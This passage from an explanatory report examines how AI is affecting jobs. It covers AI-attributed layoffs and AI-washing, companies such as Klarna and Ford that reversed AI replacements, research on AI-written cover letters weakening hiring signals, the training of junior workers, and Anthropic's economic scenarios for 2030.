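Employers may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, which critics call AI-washing. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives a total of 75,321 cuts for November 2026, up 71% from October. Employers attributed 20,992 of these to AI, more than 16 times as many as in October, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. From January to November, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, or 21% of all cuts announced in that period.

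The sixteenfold jump must come mostly from the timing of announcements and the reasons employers chose to give, because what models can do didn't change that much in a month. Some of the plans also cover several years. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would use automation to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Much of that work is in factories and warehouses, where language models may play only a small part. Meanwhile, announced cuts for all reasons were 41% lower in the first 11 months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025.

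Some managers admit to AI-washing. People Matters reports that in a Resume.org survey of 1,000 hiring managers, 59% said they frame job cuts around AI because it "plays better with stakeholders" than admitting to budget problems. AI may still have contributed to those cuts, but the survey is a good reason not to treat employers' explanations as a measure of what AI has replaced.

Amazon has changed its explanation for shrinking its corporate workforce. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, expected the workforce to shrink because of efficiency gains from AI. After the company announced 14,000 job cuts that October, he blamed culture and too many layers of management. Amazon announced 16,000 more cuts in January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), it was looking for savings while planning more than $200 billion of capital spending for the year, much of it on data centres for AI. People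 can therefore lose their jobs because AI is expensive to build, even if it does none of their work.

The Australian airline Qantas announced 850 job cuts as part of what it called an AI-driven overhaul, which also moves some office work overseas. Duneja (2026) reports in *The AI layoff question* that a union accused Qantas of using AI "to launder their cuts to Australian jobs". One way to test this charge is to find out who does the work after the cuts. If people in another country do the same tasks in the same number of hours, AI has not replaced anyone.

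### Reversals and lasting replacements

Some companies have found that they expected too much of AI. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its chatbot did the work of 700 customer service agents. That figure described how much work the chatbot handled, not how well it did the work. Klarna froze hiring, and its headcount fell by about 22%, mostly because it didn't replace people who left, according to IBISWorld's *The Doorman Fallacy*. Fortune (2025) reported in May that Klarna was recruiting again so that customers could always reach a human. Its chief executive acknowledged that AI was cheaper but gave worse results, and the company moved some engineers and marketing staff into customer support.

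Commonwealth Bank of Australia changed course faster. In 2025 it cut more than 40 customer service jobs and introduced an AI voice bot, but the bot couldn't cope with the workload, Quartz reports. Calls increased, and the bank reversed the cuts. It later admitted it "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", according to TechSpot's *More companies are rehiring workers they replaced with AI*.

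Ford's problems took longer to correct. Charles Poon, who heads vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had wrongly assumed that AI could turn its design requirements into a high-quality product without experienced people overseeing it. When automated systems failed to catch quality problems, Ford hired 350 veteran engineers over three years. It kept its AI tools, which the engineers have overhauled. According to Ford's chief executive, lower warranty and recall costs have saved the company hundreds of millions of dollars. The case is weak evidence about current agents because the hiring began about three years ago and the tools may not have been language models.

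Other cuts have lasted. The payments company Block, which has attributed large job cuts to AI, had fewer than 6,000 employees in August 2026, according to TechRadar's *The AI layoff narrative is missing the real story*. The smaller workforce doesn't prove that AI took over the work, because a company that does less work also needs fewer people.

The clearest successes are smaller, such as Epoch AI's partly automated charts. Eugene Kuznietsov, who left digital marketing to start a door and window company in Toronto, uses Claude Code for much of the company's administration. He might otherwise have hired someone to do it, but layoff counts don't include jobs that were never created.

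The cases that newspapers report are not a representative sample. Suppose that 100 companies replace staff with AI and 20 regret it. If newspapers report half of the failures and one in twenty of the successes, readers will see ten failures and four successes, which suggests a failure rate of 71% when the true rate is 20%. Coverage can also make replacement look more successful than it is, since companies like to announce early successes, as Klarna did, and rarely publicise a slow decline in quality.

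Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed staff cuts to AI will rehire people for similar work under different job titles.

### Why cover letters have lost value

AI can also make it harder for employers to judge people. A cover letter is partly what economists call a signal, an idea that Michael Spence developed in 1973. A signal reveals ability if weak applicants find it more costly to send than strong ones do. Let B be what an applicant expects to gain from sending a carefully tailored letter, and let s and w be what writing it costs a strong and a weak applicant. Only strong applicants write one if

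s < B < w

For example, suppose a tailored letter is worth $5 to either applicant, and the time to write it costs a strong applicant $2 and a weak one $8. An employer who receives a tailored letter can infer that the applicant is strong, even if the letter contains no evidence of skill. If a chatbot cuts both costs to ten cents, everyone sends a tailored letter and the employer can't infer anything from it.

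Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this with data from the website Freelancer.com. They studied about 61,000 small coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which attracted 2.7 million applications. A language model scored each applicant's letter from 0 to 18, mostly for how closely it responded to the particular job, and letters nearly identical to another by the same worker lost points. They then calculated the price cut that would improve an applicant's chances of being hired as much as a letter scoring one standard deviation higher.

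| | Before ChatGPT | Late March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Price reduction with the same effect as a better letter | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Average score for letters | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Average time spent on an application | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes |
| Did better letters predict a five-star rating for the finished job? | Yes | No |

Before ChatGPT, even a minute or two of effort on an application letter helped employers find people who would do the job well. Letters written with the website's own AI tool later averaged 11.88 points, and those that workers spent longer on tended to score lower. Letters also came to have less influence on whom employers hired, which suggests that employers noticed a good letter had become a weaker sign of who would do the job well.

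Galdin and Silbert then used the data from before ChatGPT to simulate a market in which employers learn nothing from letters. Workers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they found it hard to compete on price alone. Employers were slightly better off because lower wages more than made up for weaker hires.

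The simulation probably overstates the change so far, since letters still had some value in 2024 and employers can look for other evidence. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that employers on the same website looked for such evidence. In the five months after the AI tool launched in April 2023, the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, while the correlation between a reply and the worker's reputation score rose by 22%. Cui, Dias and Ye found no change in overall hiring or wages, but they call this result preliminary.

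A reputation is harder to fake than a letter, but newcomers don't have one. The freelance results may not apply to companies that hire permanent staff, because they can use interviews and trial tasks. If these companies rely more on experience instead, graduates will find it harder to get a first job, even where AI can't do the work.

### Who will learn to check the drafts?

If firms stop hiring juniors because models draft well, fewer people may learn how to check the drafts. A senior analyst might question the coffee-machine report's 12% growth rate because they spent years copying figures from trade tables. Someone who has only read finished reports may not know which row of those tables to check.

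A shortage would take a long time to appear. Suppose an industry hires ten junior analysts a year, half of them become senior after six years, and each of those then works for another 20 years. It will have 100 senior analysts. If it starts hiring eight juniors a year instead, the number of senior analysts will not change for six years. It will fall to 96 after ten years and eventually to 80. A firm that trains juniors also risks losing them to competitors, so each firm may prefer to let others do the training even if they will all need experienced staff.

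Several findings support the concern. Firms are already hiring fewer juniors for jobs exposed to AI, and Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that the remaining juniors were getting senior work instead. In an experiment by Eleftheriou and colleagues, people learned less from a standard chatbot than from one that gave hints. Ford could repair its AI tools because it could still find engineers who had learned the work without them.

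There is also evidence against it. The same experiment suggests that AI can help people learn if it leaves some of the work to them. IBM, which cut thousands of jobs last year, said in February that it would triple entry-level hiring, including for roles that involve overseeing AI. Juniors might learn by checking a model's drafts against the sources, and better models may reduce the number of expert checkers firms need. Nobody can settle this yet, because most of the juniors firms would have hired since ChatGPT's release would still be juniors.

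### Leaving a career because of a forecast

Workers also act on what they expect AI to do. SmarterArticles retells recent newspaper interviews with people who left office careers in the United States and Canada. One software engineer, who hadn't lost his job, joined the police partly because corporate work no longer felt secure. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of software developers to grow by 10% between 2025 and 2035. But he also said that AI had taken much of the fun out of programming, which an employment forecast doesn't address.

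These are individual stories, and nobody knows how many people have made such a change. In a survey of more than 3,000 white-collar professionals in late 2025, over 60% said they would consider a skilled trade for greater stability, but many of them may never switch. If many young people were avoiding exposed jobs, employers would probably have to raise pay to attract them. Young workers' pay in those jobs has not grown unusually fast, so weaker demand from employers is a better explanation for most of the decline in junior employment.

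Some of the most alarming forecasts come from companies that build AI. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Fortune (2026) reports that by May 2026 he had moderated his position and was describing automation as a way to multiply output. American unemployment was 4.1% in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

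In September Anthropic published three scenarios for the American economy in 2030, in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*:

- **Modest:** AI has about as much effect as the internet did, and GDP is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI.
- **Substantial:** AI can do half of all knowledge work, though people still do most of it without AI. GDP is 8.3% higher, and knowledge workers' pay is flat.
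- **Extreme:** AI does nearly all knowledge tasks better than people and by itself. GDP is 32.4% higher, but knowledge workers' pay falls by more than 10% and unemployment rises above the level of a typical recession.

Anthropic also surveyed 10,980 Americans in August. The typical respondent's answers implied a future close to the substantial scenario, with unemployment of around 5%. About a tenth of respondents had views that fit the extreme scenario.

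Some economists who reviewed the model doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, and some thought the extreme scenario was only a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated changes already visible in the data. Users of the model have to guess how quickly firms will adopt AI, which depends partly on what employers believe about the future. A manager who freezes hiring after reading the extreme scenario makes that scenario slightly more likely. There is no evidence so far that the scenarios have changed anyone's plans.

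### Could early cuts turn out to be right?

Cuts that look premature may prove right if AI keeps improving as fast as it did in 2026. The best agent's score on the Remote Labor Index rose about tenfold between the spring and November. An employer who used the spring results to plan for 2027 would have badly underestimated what agents could do by the end of 2026. The executives who overestimated job cuts in 2025 may also have been wrong only about when the cuts would come.

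But a firm that expects AI to improve doesn't necessarily gain by cutting jobs now. In the earlier example, a market analysis cost $400 with an analyst and $481 with a model that succeeded 70% of the time. If the model's success rate rose to 90%, the analysis would cost $217. A firm that needs 100 analyses a year would lose $8,100 by switching a year too early, then save $18,300 a year once the model improved. If it kept its analysts for that first year, it would avoid the loss and still get the later savings.

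Switching early makes sense only if waiting would hurt the firm, for example because it needs a year to reorganise its work around the model. That makes a hiring freeze easier to defend than layoffs. A new analyst may need two years of training before the firm recovers the cost, so it matters what models will be able to do in 2028. An experienced analyst is already useful and can catch the model's mistakes while it improves. If the model doesn't improve, a firm that has only frozen hiring can start recruiting again, but one that has dismissed its experienced analysts may have to spend years hiring people who know the work, as Ford did.
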